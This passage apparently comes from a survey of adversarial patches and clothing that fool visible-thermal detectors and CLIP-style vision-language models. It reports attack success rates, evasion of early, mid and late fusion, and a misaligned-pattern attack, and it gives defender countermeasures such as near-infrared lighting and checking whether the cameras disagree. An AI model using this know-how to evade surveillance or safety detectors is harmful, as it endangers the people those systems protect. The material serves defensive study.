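A second camera might therefore catch many of the vehicles that the thermal one misses, or very few. Results from a related attack suggest that failures in the two bands may overlap almost as much as possible. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Visible-Infrared VLMs* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack on models that combine images with language, and counted it as a success only if one patch shape fooled the model in both bands. The attack fooled OpenAI's CLIP on 69.5% of visible images, 84.5% of infrared images and both images in 67.8% of pairs. If the failures had been unrelated, the last figure would have been about 59%. However, this was a digital test of classification,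 and the search chose a separate texture for each band without checking that any real material could produce both.

A system with visible and thermal cameras can merge the two images at the start (early fusion), the network's internal features (mid-fusion) or the results at the end (late fusion), or it can run two separate detectors. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) demonstrates clothing that hides its wearer from all four kinds of system, so keeping the detectors separate is not enough to stop a pattern designed for both bands.

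Merging visible and infrared images also creates a weakness, because the detector relies on an object being in the same place in both. *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026) exploits this by shifting the infrared part of its pattern away from the visible target. Separate detectors for the two images don't depend on this alignment.

Neither *CDUPatch* nor *MEC-Patch* includes a test against a defence. Of the two, only *CDUPatch* includes physical trials, in which drones filmed cars with a printed board 1.2 metres wide on the roof. Long and colleagues put the patch's effective range at 10 to 100 metres but don't give success rates for each distance.

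At night, the printed colours of *CDUPatch* no longer help an attacker, who could use cold packs instead. An ordinary camera would then capture little without a lamp. A near-infrared lamp and a camera sensitive to its light would help the defender without visibly lighting the scene.

In daylight, a defender can also treat disagreement between the cameras as a warning. If the visible-light detector finds a person where the thermal one finds nobody, someone should look at the images. This would catch attacks that fool only one camera, but it would cause false alarms at thermal crossover.
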